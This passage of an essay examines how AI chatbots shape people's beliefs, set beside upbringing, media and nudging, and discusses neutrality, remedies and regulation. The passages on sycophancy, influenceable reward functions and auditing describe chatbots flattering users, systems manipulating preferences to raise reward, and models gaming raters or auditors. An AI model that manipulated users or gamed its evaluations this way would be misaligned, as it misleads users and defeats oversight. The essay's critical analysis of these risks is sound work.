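Although almost every feature in the table has a precedent, no older influence combined them all. Network television had a huge audience but couldn't answer viewers' questions, while a priest could answer questions but served only one parish. If people had 100 million fifteen-minute conversations with chatbots every day, replacing the chatbots would take about three million people working eight hours a day. Those people would fully match the chatbots only if their employer could also change what they all say overnight.

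Those three million people could also refuse. A teacher who doubts a textbook may skip a chapter or tell the class what she really thinks. Farrell and Shalizi describe how rulers could get around this kind of difficulty by using a language model to explain how an official doctrine applies to situations its writers never considered, such as how China's economic strategy applies to ball-bearing factories. A government could use the model to answer questions in every classroom without needing teachers to agree with it.

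This is a limited version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which ideas would still need human believers but could spread with far fewer human teachers. It could also harm the government that tried it, because officials who relied on the model would have more trouble seeing facts that the doctrine obscures. Farrell and Shalizi compare this to China under Mao, when exaggerated harvest figures led the central government to take too much grain, and more than 30 million people starved.

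### Is the influence of similar size?

The experiments allow some comparisons between AI and older influences, but each of them is unfair in at least one way.

| Comparison | Result | Why it is unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and human persuaders, both by text | Chatbots led by 4 to 8 points right after the conversation and by 1.5 points 5 to 10 months later | Typing slows people down more than speaking does |
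| Chatbots and political advertisements | Chatbots moved voters more | Participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot |
| Two AI summaries and three years of new textbooks | Both shifted attitudes by very roughly 10 to 20% of a standard deviation | Researchers measured one effect after minutes, the other up to nearly four years after school |
| An AI system and people passing on a bias about faces | The AI system passed on a much larger bias | Quick judgements about faces aren't settled beliefs |
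| The cost of persuading a voter | $48 to $75 by chatbot, $100 by traditional methods | Traditional methods currently scale better |

The comparison with human persuaders is the fairest because the humans and the AI argued about the same proposals through the same channel. Its result also exceeds what some scientists had expected. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on experiments published before the one with champion debaters, concluded that AI was very good at persuasion but probably not superhuman.

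The comparison with advertisements in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* leaves out whether a campaign can get voters to take part. A voter can see an advertisement while waiting for a football match to resume, but has to choose to spend six minutes talking to a chatbot. A campaign can save money on each voter who talks to its chatbot but run out of willing voters, which may be why the cost estimates look less favourable to chatbots at scale. The two survey experiments behind those estimates, described in Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), found chatbots and traditional methods equally persuasive per person.

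A company with a popular chatbot doesn't have this problem, because its users start the conversations themselves. Nobody has measured the chatbot's total influence on their opinions. That influence would depend on how many people ask about a subject, how far each person's opinion moves, and whether those opinions move in the same direction. A very sycophantic chatbot could change millions of people's opinions without changing the average. A latent bias could shift the average while moving each person too little for anyone to notice. Fox News shifted the vote by less than one percentage point, which was probably enough to decide an election.

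A single written conversation with a chatbot seems at least as persuasive as one with a skilled person. Nobody has compared whether years of using chatbots change people as much as years of school or television.

### Does it deserve the same treatment?

Even if AI influence works like older influences and is about as strong, treating it the same way could mean quite strict rules. Societies never had one set of rules for all the older influences. Farrell and colleagues list some of the institutions that people created, through long and deliberate effort, to limit the damage, such as editors and libel laws for print, election law for democracies and deposit insurance for banks.

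The rules for print also rely on print being public. If a newspaper prints a false story about a reactor, the operator can read it and demand a correction, and a rival paper can point out the mistake. When a chatbot tells a user something false, that user may be the only person who sees it. In this respect, a chatbot is more like a doctor or lawyer giving private advice than a newspaper. Many countries require doctors and lawyers to have a licence and to act in the interest of their patients or clients.

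Even when a slant is public, it can be hard to correct. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators bought grain from farmers and mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to sell it at the higher grade's price. Farmers felt robbed, but they had trouble mobilising against rules that looked merely technical. Ordinary people could find it just as hard to challenge the way a developer selects training text or instructs raters, even if the company published every detail.

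Trusting a chatbot raises some of the same problems as trusting a newspaper. If two newspapers carry the same news agency report, the second adds little evidence that the report is true. Likewise, two chatbots that learned from the same articles provide little more evidence than one. But a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can adjust its answer to what a particular person has just said. If Anna tells a chatbot that she is afraid of reactors and it agrees with her, its agreement is weaker evidence than the same answer would be if she hadn't given her opinion.

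## Whether a belief is worse for having been conditioned

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Similarly, if Anna had grown up in Lyon instead of Munich, in a country that gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, she would probably fear them less. But where she grew up doesn't affect how dangerous reactors are, so it isn't obvious whether noticing the influence of her upbringing should make her less sure of her belief.

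Anna's Munich childhood is what philosophers call an irrelevant influence. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines this as something that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Anna's childhood is no evidence about whether reactors in general are safe, but it is good evidence about whether parents in Munich worried about sandpits in 1986.

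Mill thought people could still rely on beliefs of this kind as long as others were free to argue against them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen found the problem harder to resolve.

### Cohen's argument

In 1961 Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to divide truths into analytic and synthetic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an analytic sentence, which is true because of what its words mean. "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on how much pediatricians earn. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, denied that truths could be divided this way. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments and rejected them, but most philosophers of his generation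 who studied at Harvard accepted them.

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, Cohen concludes that in some sense he believes in the distinction because he went to Oxford. This disturbs him, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. He sees the same problem in religion and politics, and puts it as an argument with three premises:

1. It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know you lack good reason to prefer it.
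2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people can see that they hold a belief rather than its rival because of their upbringing, and not because their grounds are better.
4. So these beliefs are irrational.

Suppose Anna has an identical twin, Claire, who grew up in Lyon and thinks reactors are safe enough. Each knows the other's arguments and realises that she would probably hold the other's view if they had swapped homes. Cohen argues that their upbringing, rather than the quality of their reasons, explains why they disagree. He doesn't claim that either twin lacks reasons or has failed to think about them. He exempts cases where one side clearly has better evidence. Someone raised to believe that the earth is round needn't worry about a twin raised to believe that it is flat.

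Anna might reply that she knows the case against nuclear power in much more depth than the case for it. That would explain how two intelligent people can disagree, but it doesn't help her decide who is right, because Claire probably knows the opposite case just as deeply. Another reply is that such beliefs are mostly religious or political, and that people should give them up anyway because emotion makes them suspect. But few people are emotional about the analytic/synthetic distinction, and Cohen thinks the same reasoning would also require people to give up a great many everyday beliefs.

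Cohen isn't sure that his argument is sound. Its weakest step is probably the second premise, because whether it holds depends on what counts as justification. If Anna may use the danger of reactors as proof that she judges them better than Claire does, she can always meet its requirement. Otherwise she needs independent proof, which people rarely have even for beliefs that seem reasonable.

### Does the cause add anything to the disagreement?

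A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember his name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief, so merely learning that a belief has a cause isn't a reason to doubt it.

White argues that Cohen's real problem is that many intelligent, well-informed philosophers disagree with him, not where his belief came from. Their disagreement would be just as troubling if he had never thought about Oxford's influence. White also considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that they would reject the distinction if it had any. He accepts that Cohen should still worry, but thinks this worry is also about disagreement.

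Vavova replies that people can have reason to distrust a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country into sharing a view, a citizen who found out should doubt that view even if she had never met anyone who disagreed. Disagreement and irrelevant influences can both be evidence of error, but they often suggest different errors. If two people disagree about a sum, one of them has probably simply miscalculated, whereas brainwashing would distort a person's judgement systematically.

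Vavova seems right about this, and it matters most for influences that reach almost everyone. The more people a slanted chatbot persuades, the fewer are left to disagree with them, so the people it persuades need another way to discover the slant.

### When an influence should worry us

Vavova imagines a woman who watches a video in a laboratory and then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill patients. She finds the data convincing and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell her that they hid cues in the video shown to half the participants, to push them towards a particular reading of the data. They won't tell her which half she was in.

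The woman can't reassure herself by saying, "Pets do help, so I must have been in the other half," because that would use the belief in question as evidence for itself. Suppose she normally reads such data correctly 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time after seeing the cues. If she is equally likely to be in either half, her confidence should fall from 90% to 70%. The experimenters could also have been influenced by hidden cues at some point, but they needn't become less confident, because they have no particular reason to think they were.

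Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers. If there is a correct answer about the analytic-synthetic distinction, one of the two schools was leading most of its students to the wrong answer, and he had no independent reason to think that school was Harvard. So he should have become less confident in his own answer.

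If Quine had been very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer a bore, and if students tend to believe charismatic teachers whether or not they are right, Cohen could reasonably have suspected that the Harvard students were the ones who had been misled.

It is less clear how far people should trust the view they get by setting a belief aside. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, points out that people sometimes keep a belief even though they recognise that this view counts against it. She considers and rejects several proposals about when to defer to this view. Some influences are worrying but don't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi (2023) argues that they can still give a person reason to address the worry. For Anna, that could mean checking the figures on reactor deaths before deciding whether to change her mind.

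### Why a blanket argument undermines itself

If we ignore these distinctions and call every belief with an irrelevant influence behind it irrational, we must also call our belief in that blanket argument irrational, because irrelevant influences have helped shape all our beliefs. Cohen, for example, might never have found his premises plausible if he had become a plumber instead of a philosopher. This doesn't prove that the argument's conclusion is false, but it means that nobody can rationally use the argument to give up her other beliefs while still believing the argument.

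A milder rule is to keep a belief only if you have independent reason to think you are reliable about such things. Vavova rejects this too, because it also leads to doubting nearly everything. To check her judgement about reactors, Anna has to rely on her memory and her ability to reason. If she had to check these without relying on them, she would have nothing left to check them with. Vavova's own principle avoids this because it only requires Anna to respond to evidence that she is unreliable.

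The drawback is that someone who never encounters such evidence has no reason to revise her beliefs, however badly her upbringing misled her. This gap is serious because some kinds of upbringing work partly by keeping that evidence away.

### Ordinary upbringing and indoctrination

DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, describe Ernest, an invented minister in 1880s New York who preaches against votes for women. He once sympathised with a feminist book his aunt had given him, but his seminary teachers rebuked him for it, and his community later reinforced his opposition. His aunt tells him that he only opposes women's suffrage because of how he grew up. DiPaolo and Simpson think this kind of challenge can make him ask whether he has been indoctrinated, as well as remind him that people disagree.

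They describe indoctrination as a matter of degree and suggest five signs of it: teachers discourage doubts, treat belief as loyalty to the group, tell students to distrust anyone who disagrees, teach them to be proud of believing and ashamed of doubting, and repeat the doctrine far more than is needed to learn it.

Ordinary upbringing also uses fear. A father who sternly tells his toddler not to touch a hot stove gives her no reasons, but she couldn't follow them yet, and the warning doesn't stop her from understanding them later. DiPaolo and Simpson contrast this with telling a child that people who stop believing in God are damned, which makes it harder for her to think about the question even when she is old enough. Keeping five-year-old Anna out of the sandpit was much more like the stove warning. Her parents would have come closer to indoctrinating her if they had treated her questions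 as a betrayal when she was fifteen.

DiPaolo and Simpson also claim that indoctrination, in practice, produces more false beliefs than true ones. They think even religious believers should accept this. A Christian who thinks that most indoctrinated people end up with other worldviews must think that indoctrination usually teaches falsehoods. On this view, learning that you have been indoctrinated is a little like learning that a headline came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. You should conclude that the headline is probably false, rather than merely ignore it.

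This reasoning works better for entire religions than for yes-or-no questions. If ten incompatible religions each indoctrinate the same number of children, at least nine in ten of them learn a false religion. But if half of all indoctrinated children learn that reactors are too dangerous and half learn that they aren't, half of the children get the right answer. Their indoctrination is useless as evidence, but it doesn't suggest that they are wrong. DiPaolo and Simpson note that their argument would mostly survive if indoctrination were merely unreliable, since people would still have to become less confident, though not by as much.

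*Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* offers a different account, in which the problem is what people learn rather than how they learn it. On this account, a doctrine indoctrinates if it produces closed-minded belief by teaching that seriously considering the alternatives is wicked or foolish. This can happen without bypassing anyone's reasoning, so a patient and friendly chatbot could indoctrinate Anna by convincing her that only a bad mother would take the other side seriously.

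### How much agreement is worth

Anna may feel safer in a belief if her parents, her teacher and the evening news all agree on it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that such agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word.

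Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. For each new source that supports a claim,

new odds = old odds × (chance that the source says this if the claim is true / chance that it says this if the claim is false)

The chance that a source repeats a claim if it is true, and the chance if it is false, both have to account for what earlier sources said. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and one source, on its own, multiplies the odds by 3. A second source that always copies the first will repeat the claim whether or not it is true, so it multiplies the odds by 1. If the second source instead checks the claim, and repeats every true claim but only half of the false ones, it multiplies the odds by 2.

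| Five sources that support the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| One original source, and four that each check it separately and catch half of all mistakes | 48 to 1 | 98% |
| One original source, and four that copy it | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Someone repeating a claim adds some evidence for it if they would have noticed a mistake. But a chatbot that has merely absorbed Anna's opinion and repeats it to her, as in the feedback loop, gives her no new evidence.

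### A parent, a newspaper and a chatbot

Suppose Anna's father told her that nuclear power causes more deaths per unit of electricity than coal. Her colleague Jonas read in a newspaper that coal causes more, and a chatbot told her daughter Mia the same. All three trust their source, but how much they should trust it depends on facts none of them has mentioned.

One of these facts is how reliable the source is on this question. Anna's father was sensible about the sandpit, but he had no good way to compare death rates. The news showed him an exploded reactor but not the people who died from breathing coal smoke. Whether the newspaper is a good source depends on whether the reporter read a competent study or rewrote a press release.

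The reliability of the chatbot's answer that coal is worse depends partly on what Mia had said to it. Suppose the chatbot flatters its users, agreeing with them 95% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. If Mia had said she thought coal was worse, its agreement would multiply the odds that she was right by 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6. If she had said she thought nuclear power was worse, its disagreement would multiply the odds that she was wrong by 0.4 / 0.05, or 8, so the same answer would be much better evidence.

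Jonas and Mia may also be less independent than they seem, since the chatbot may have learned its answer from articles like the one Jonas read. Their agreement is stronger evidence if the chatbot found the original study and compared its figures with others. Anna's father may have repeated what the neighbours said, in which case fifty worried parents in the same street were not fifty independent sources.

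Finally, it matters whether anyone would notice a mistake. Anna's father might have listened to objections or taken them as an insult. Other readers might catch a mistake in Jonas's newspaper. Mia can ask the chatbot for its sources and look them up. Arguing with it is a poorer test, because a chatbot that gives in to every objection responds to evidence no better than one that never gives in. She should also ask herself what figures would change her mind, because even an accurate source can leave someone with a belief they won't reconsider.

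We can't settle any of this just by knowing that a belief came from an AI system, or from one's father. Knowing that Mia's belief came from an AI system gives her independent reason to doubt it only if such systems often get this kind of question wrong, or if something in the conversation made a mistake likely. If she has offloaded the belief and can't remember what she asked or what reasons the chatbot gave, she will find it hard to tell whether either is true.

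These tests are harder to apply to Anna's original belief that nuclear power is too dangerous to use. She and Claire could agree on every death rate and still disagree about how much a rare catastrophe should count. Nobody can look up how often a parent or a chatbot has been right about that. Cohen's argument is therefore more troubling for this belief than for the comparison with coal.

### Does endorsing a belief make it your own?

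A belief can be true and well supported without being a person's own. One natural proposal is that Anna's belief is her own if she endorses it after thinking it over, but the standards she uses to judge it also came from somewhere. She may decide that one terrible accident should count for more than thousands of scattered deaths partly because she spent those weeks in 1986 surrounded by frightened adults.

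In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele gives an example where endorsing a value isn't enough to make it one's own. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things as well, so their dean has brainwashers secretly replace her values with copies of Ann's. Beth wakes up wanting to work all day, reflects on this and approves. She now endorses her values as fully as Ann does, but they hardly seem to be her own.

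Mele thinks the brainwashing matters because it bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values that she can't practically get rid of. By this standard, Anna's parents probably did nothing similar in the sandpit, because a five-year-old has little of this ability to bypass. A chatbot that manipulated her at 45 would bypass the ability she had developed by then.

Requiring that Anna's standards also be her own before her endorsement counts is too strict if she can make them her own only by endorsing them with further standards. Those further standards would have to pass the same test, and so on back to infancy, so no one could pass. The requirement fails for much the same reason as the blanket argument, because Anna would have to judge her upbringing without using anything she got from it.

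John Christman, another philosopher of autonomy, avoids this by asking how a desire developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposes roughly that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to that process. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free from self-deception and from anything that inhibits it. The same test gives plausible results for beliefs. Anna might look back on the sandpit and find nothing to object to. Ernest might not object to his schooling either, but the rebukes he received may have taught him not to question it, so his lack of objection counts for less.

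Christman's account depends heavily on the condition about inhibited reflection, which is also the hardest one for a person to check in their own case. If Ernest can't think freely about his schooling, he may not be able to tell that he can't. One useful sign is whether a person has ever used something she learned from her upbringing to question something else it taught her. Anna learned to compare figures at the same school that had her read a novel about a reactor accident, and in 2026 comparing figures made her less sure of what the novel had taught her. This suggests that her upbringing left her able to revise her beliefs, though it doesn't prove that she has revised this one correctly.

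Chatbots complicate this because people can also use them to reflect. If Anna asks a chatbot whether she was right to believe what it told her about reactors, its answer isn't an independent check, even if the answer is honest. She could get a better one by looking up the figures herself, or by talking to someone like Claire, who grew up with different assumptions.

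## Whether the influence can be avoided or only managed

Even if Anna looks up the figures on reactor deaths herself, somebody has decided which deaths to count and which figures to put at the top of the page. The claim that people can manage such influence but never avoid it is older than chatbots, and its best-known versions are about rewards, pension plans and cafeterias.

### Does refusing to control people set them free?

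In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), B. F. Skinner argued that genes and surroundings fully determine what people do. Refusing to control people, he wrote, leaves control "not to the person himself" but to other parts of the environment (quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 5*, 2021). A teacher who refuses to control her pupils therefore doesn't free them. Skinner concluded that experts should deliberately design the environment, using rewards instead of punishments. He considered persuasion a weak form of control, and said defenders of freedom tolerate it only because it doesn't work very well.

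Chomsky (1971) replied in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* that Skinner offers no evidence that control passes to the environment when a person gives it up. Skinner's claim follows only if the environment already controls everything, which is the claim in dispute. Chomsky also denied that persuasion is control in Skinner's sense. In the laboratory, a reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, but reading a book can't reward someone for something they haven't done yet. And if persuading people only meant mentioning pleasant and unpleasant things, an argument would work just as well with its steps in random order.

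Chomsky seems right to distinguish persuasion from control. If all influence is control, a chatbot that shows Anna the death rates is doing the same thing as one that makes her feel like a bad mother. But his criticism doesn't refute the weaker claim that some influence is unavoidable. If Anna's parents had never mentioned reactors, she would still have picked up some view of them from classmates or the news. That is true whether or not Skinner's theory is, but it doesn't settle who should influence her, or how.

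### The cafeteria

Sunstein and Thaler (2003) make a more modest argument in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, using the example of a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could arrange the food to make them healthier, arrange it at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own. If the order affects what people choose, there may be no fact about what they would choose on their own, so the last option may be impossible, even though it sounds the most respectful. Employers have the same problem with pensions, since far more employees save when the company enrols them automatically and lets them opt out.

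Sunstein and Thaler conclude that some paternalism, meaning steering people for their own good, is unavoidable, and they call opposition to it "a literal nonstarter". They recommend a form of it that leaves people free to choose something else.

The conclusion that paternalism is unavoidable is too strong. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, point out that a cafeteria director who arranges the food to maximise profits, or at random, isn't being paternalistic. Hardly anyone denies the weaker claim that any arrangement will have some effect on what people choose.

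The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when nobody can avoid it, but they object that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted in Collins, 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). If a government could get people to brush their teeth by flashing a message on television too briefly for them to notice, Hausman and Welch think this might threaten liberty more than a seat-belt law, because a driver who obeys the law still decides to do so. They admit that an honest argument may succeed because of the speaker's smile, but they see a huge difference in aim between offering someone reasons and exploiting their inattention.

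Ivanković and Moles reply that a person who knows enough can't avoid this kind of control. In their version of the example, Carolyn manages a school cafeteria and can predict the effect of every possible layout, including the current one. If she leaves it alone, she is still choosing its effects. Naïve Bill knows the effect of only one layout, so he could have avoided using that knowledge. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, similarly argues that people whose arrangements will affect others anyway may consider which choices those arrangements promote.

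A developer that has measured a slant in its chatbot's answers is in Carolyn's position, and leaving the slant in place is a decision too. A developer that has never checked is more like Bill, though not having checked is a poor excuse if checking would have been easy. But Carolyn's defence covers only the influence she can't avoid. A chatbot that answers Anna's question has to mention some facts before others, but it doesn't have to hide what it is doing or play on her fears for her children.

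### Can a person abstain?

If Anna gave up chatbots, she would still read text that AI wrote or edited. Such text is on about 24% of web pages, according to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for August 2026. At that rate, ten pages picked at random would include at least one with such text 94% of the time. Even at the 11.6% share on the best-connected websites, the chance would be 71%.

People can be exposed to AI-written text without being influenced by AI, though. If a colleague has a chatbot fix his grammar, the opinion he sends Anna is still his own. The largest shifts in the experiments came from conversations, so giving up chatbots probably removes much more of the influence than you would guess from the share of pages written by AI.

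Avoiding chatbots also has a drawback, because the comparison with coal that made Anna less sure of her belief came from one. Skinner has a point here, since someone who stops asking chatbots will probably turn to a search engine, a social media feed or a relative instead. Abstaining may be easier for groups than for individuals. If a newspaper bans AI-written articles and enforces the ban, its readers don't have to work out which articles AI wrote.

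### Can a developer be neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. The ideal of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. A position halfway between left and right is also a political position, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training text and raters have their own slants. A model's answers vary partly by chance, so even one that is balanced on average can give a particular person a one-sided answer.

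None of this shows that every answer is equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present every reasonable viewpoint, or take a side and label its slant. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike or reflect each user's own outlook, and its developer can publish its known slants. Many systems with different slants can also partly balance each other.

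All eight have drawbacks. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools, a model that only reports the current share may seem to endorse it. Presenting all sides can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one. When Fisher and colleagues tested this on models that are now outdated, Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer.

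Reflecting each user's outlook is the least convincing of the eight. Fisher and colleagues call it a "user-centric form of neutrality" and admit that it may reinforce people's biases. In practice, it would be hard to distinguish from sycophancy. If Anna fears reactors and Claire trusts them, a system that agrees with both treats them alike but misleads whichever of them is wrong.

Fisher and colleagues also propose a "Political Nutrition Label", which would separately list a model's slants on economic, social and other issues, along with their likely sources, such as the training data and the makeup of the development team. They acknowledge that knowing about a slant doesn't stop it from influencing people. But a label could still help Anna choose between chatbots, or help a journalist notice that a model has changed.

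### Which version of a person should a system serve?

A developer can't solve the problem by giving up on neutrality between political views and trying to give each user what she wants, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. If the system can change them, it needs some way of deciding which preferences to satisfy.

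Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The original Bob rates the first showing at −100, while the converted Bob rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after n showings is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

This is positive from the third showing on. So a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it has at least three turns, even though he didn't want to be converted at the start.

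The best policy by the original Bob's standards is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later asks for them, while the best policy by the converted Bob's standards is always to show them. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one set of standards to the other. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable when the same numbers are given a different story. The numbers could, for instance, describe a pupil who hates her first violin lesson and comes to love playing.

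Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Successful manipulation counts as success |
| The person's at the start | The system may stop them from changing their mind |
| Those they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on those preferences |
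| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay off |
| Those of one version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Those of every version the person could become, all of which must be at least as satisfied as without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

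They compare ordinary preference training to the standard in the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. An answer can then score well by flattering a rater or hiding something from her.

The problem is more serious for values than for facts. Whether a conspiracy theory is true doesn't depend on what Bob believes before or after a system influences him, so the system can judge his factual beliefs by the evidence. Likewise, a chatbot can use the number of deaths per unit of electricity as a standard that doesn't depend on Anna's preferences. But if a chatbot changes how much she cares about rare catastrophes, she may approve of the change afterwards even though she would have objected beforehand, and data on deaths can't settle which judgment is right. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each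 other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Developers, users and governments can still weaken harmful influence at various points in the loop between people and AI systems. The evidence for these remedies varies widely.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy instructions | AI to person | Good for false claims, in short experiments | Someone must decide what is accurate |
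| Later correction | The person's belief, afterwards | Good right after the false claim, unknown later | Someone must find out who was misled |
| Training against sycophancy | Person to AI, through ratings | Fairly good, mostly from simulations | Users may like the chatbot less |
| Warnings and labels | AI to person | Mixed | They also protect mistaken beliefs |
| Sources with separate origins | AI to person | Strong in theory, little tested | Time |
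| Forming a view before asking | AI to person | Weak | A little time |
| Outside audits for slant | AI to person, through the developer | Good at finding slants, untested at reducing them | Auditors need access and a standard |
| Research access to usage data | The whole loop | No direct effect, but needed to test the rest | Users' privacy |

Telling a chatbot to be accurate is a sensible first measure because, in experiments by Costello and colleagues, such instructions made a chatbot much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and hardly any worse at refuting them. A developer only has to add a few words to the system prompt. But these instructions can't prevent a model from misleading people with carefully selected truths, and they don't help with its influence on people's values.

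Correction also worked well in those experiments, where the researchers knew who had heard which lie and corrected it within minutes. A newspaper can print one correction for all its readers, but a chatbot company would have to search private conversations for the mistake and contact the users who had read it. A chatbot with a memory could perhaps bring up its own mistake in the next conversation, but this would need testing.

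Training against sycophancy acts on the part of the loop where people's ratings shape the model. OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update shows that a company can quickly undo an unusually bad case. Ordinary flattery is harder to remove, and even occasional flattery did harm in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues. A company that succeeds may lose users to a more flattering rival. Overdoing the training could also produce a chatbot that disagrees just to seem independent.

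People can still be influenced by a chatbot when they form a view before asking it. Participants in most of the persuasion experiments, and in the one with sad and happy faces, gave their own answer first and were influenced anyway. Writing down reasons beforehand might protect people better. A written view would at least let Anna see later how much her view has changed. If she also leaves it out of her questions, the chatbot has less opportunity to flatter her by agreeing.

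Consulting sources with separate origins helps Anna avoid counting the same evidence twice. A general warning does much less to prevent this. In the lock-in example with 100 people and trust of 0.2, the spiral stops only if the product driving it falls from 4 to 1 or less. A warning that lowered people's trust in the AI by 28%, the same percentage by which the strongest partisan warning reduced persuasion, would leave the product at about 2.9.

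Audits and research access protect people only indirectly. Auditors can compare a model's answers across languages, political figures and topics, as several research groups have done, but the developer still has to act on the results. The developer could also train the model to do well on the auditors' questions without changing much else. Research access would let researchers see whether any of these remedies work over years of ordinary use. The loss of privacy could be fairly small if outside researchers wrote the instructions for an analysis and the company ran it on its own computers, returning only totals.

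### What the rules say

In 2025 OpenAI added a rule to its Model Spec that forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. The rule covers psychological manipulation, as well as concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively.

Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to influence people's beliefs by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinions. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. According to the constitution, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is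 influencing someone.

Both companies distinguish, roughly as Hausman and Welch do, between giving people reasons and exploiting their weaknesses. Rules based on this distinction work better against manipulation than against latent bias. GPT-4o wrote slightly liberal summaries of a strike, but the slant needn't have been intended, and there was no trick to disclose. A ban on selective emphasis covers such summaries in principle, but somebody has to notice the slant first. The rules are also voluntary, so either company can change its own.

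The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
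- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that deliberately frightened a patient with invented side effects until he stopped taking a vital medicine could meet all four conditions, but one that argued openly and truthfully for a candidate would not. Latent bias mostly falls outside the ban, because it usually involves none of the banned techniques and a small shift in opinion may not lead to a harmful decision. If a chatbot misled Anna about reactors and she took no action as a result, Article 5(1)(a) would probably not apply. It is less clear whether flattery that a developer never intended could count as "purposefully manipulative".

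The article sets a minimum standard against serious manipulation. It doesn't give people a right to balanced answers and isn't meant to protect them from ordinary persuasion.

### Who gains power when someone manages the influence

Each of the stronger remedies gives somebody more say over what other people believe. A company that instructs its chatbot to be accurate decides which sources count as accurate. An auditor decides what an unslanted answer looks like. Skinner wanted to delegate control of the population to specialists, including police, priests, owners, teachers and therapists. As a safeguard, he said the controllers should belong to the group they control.

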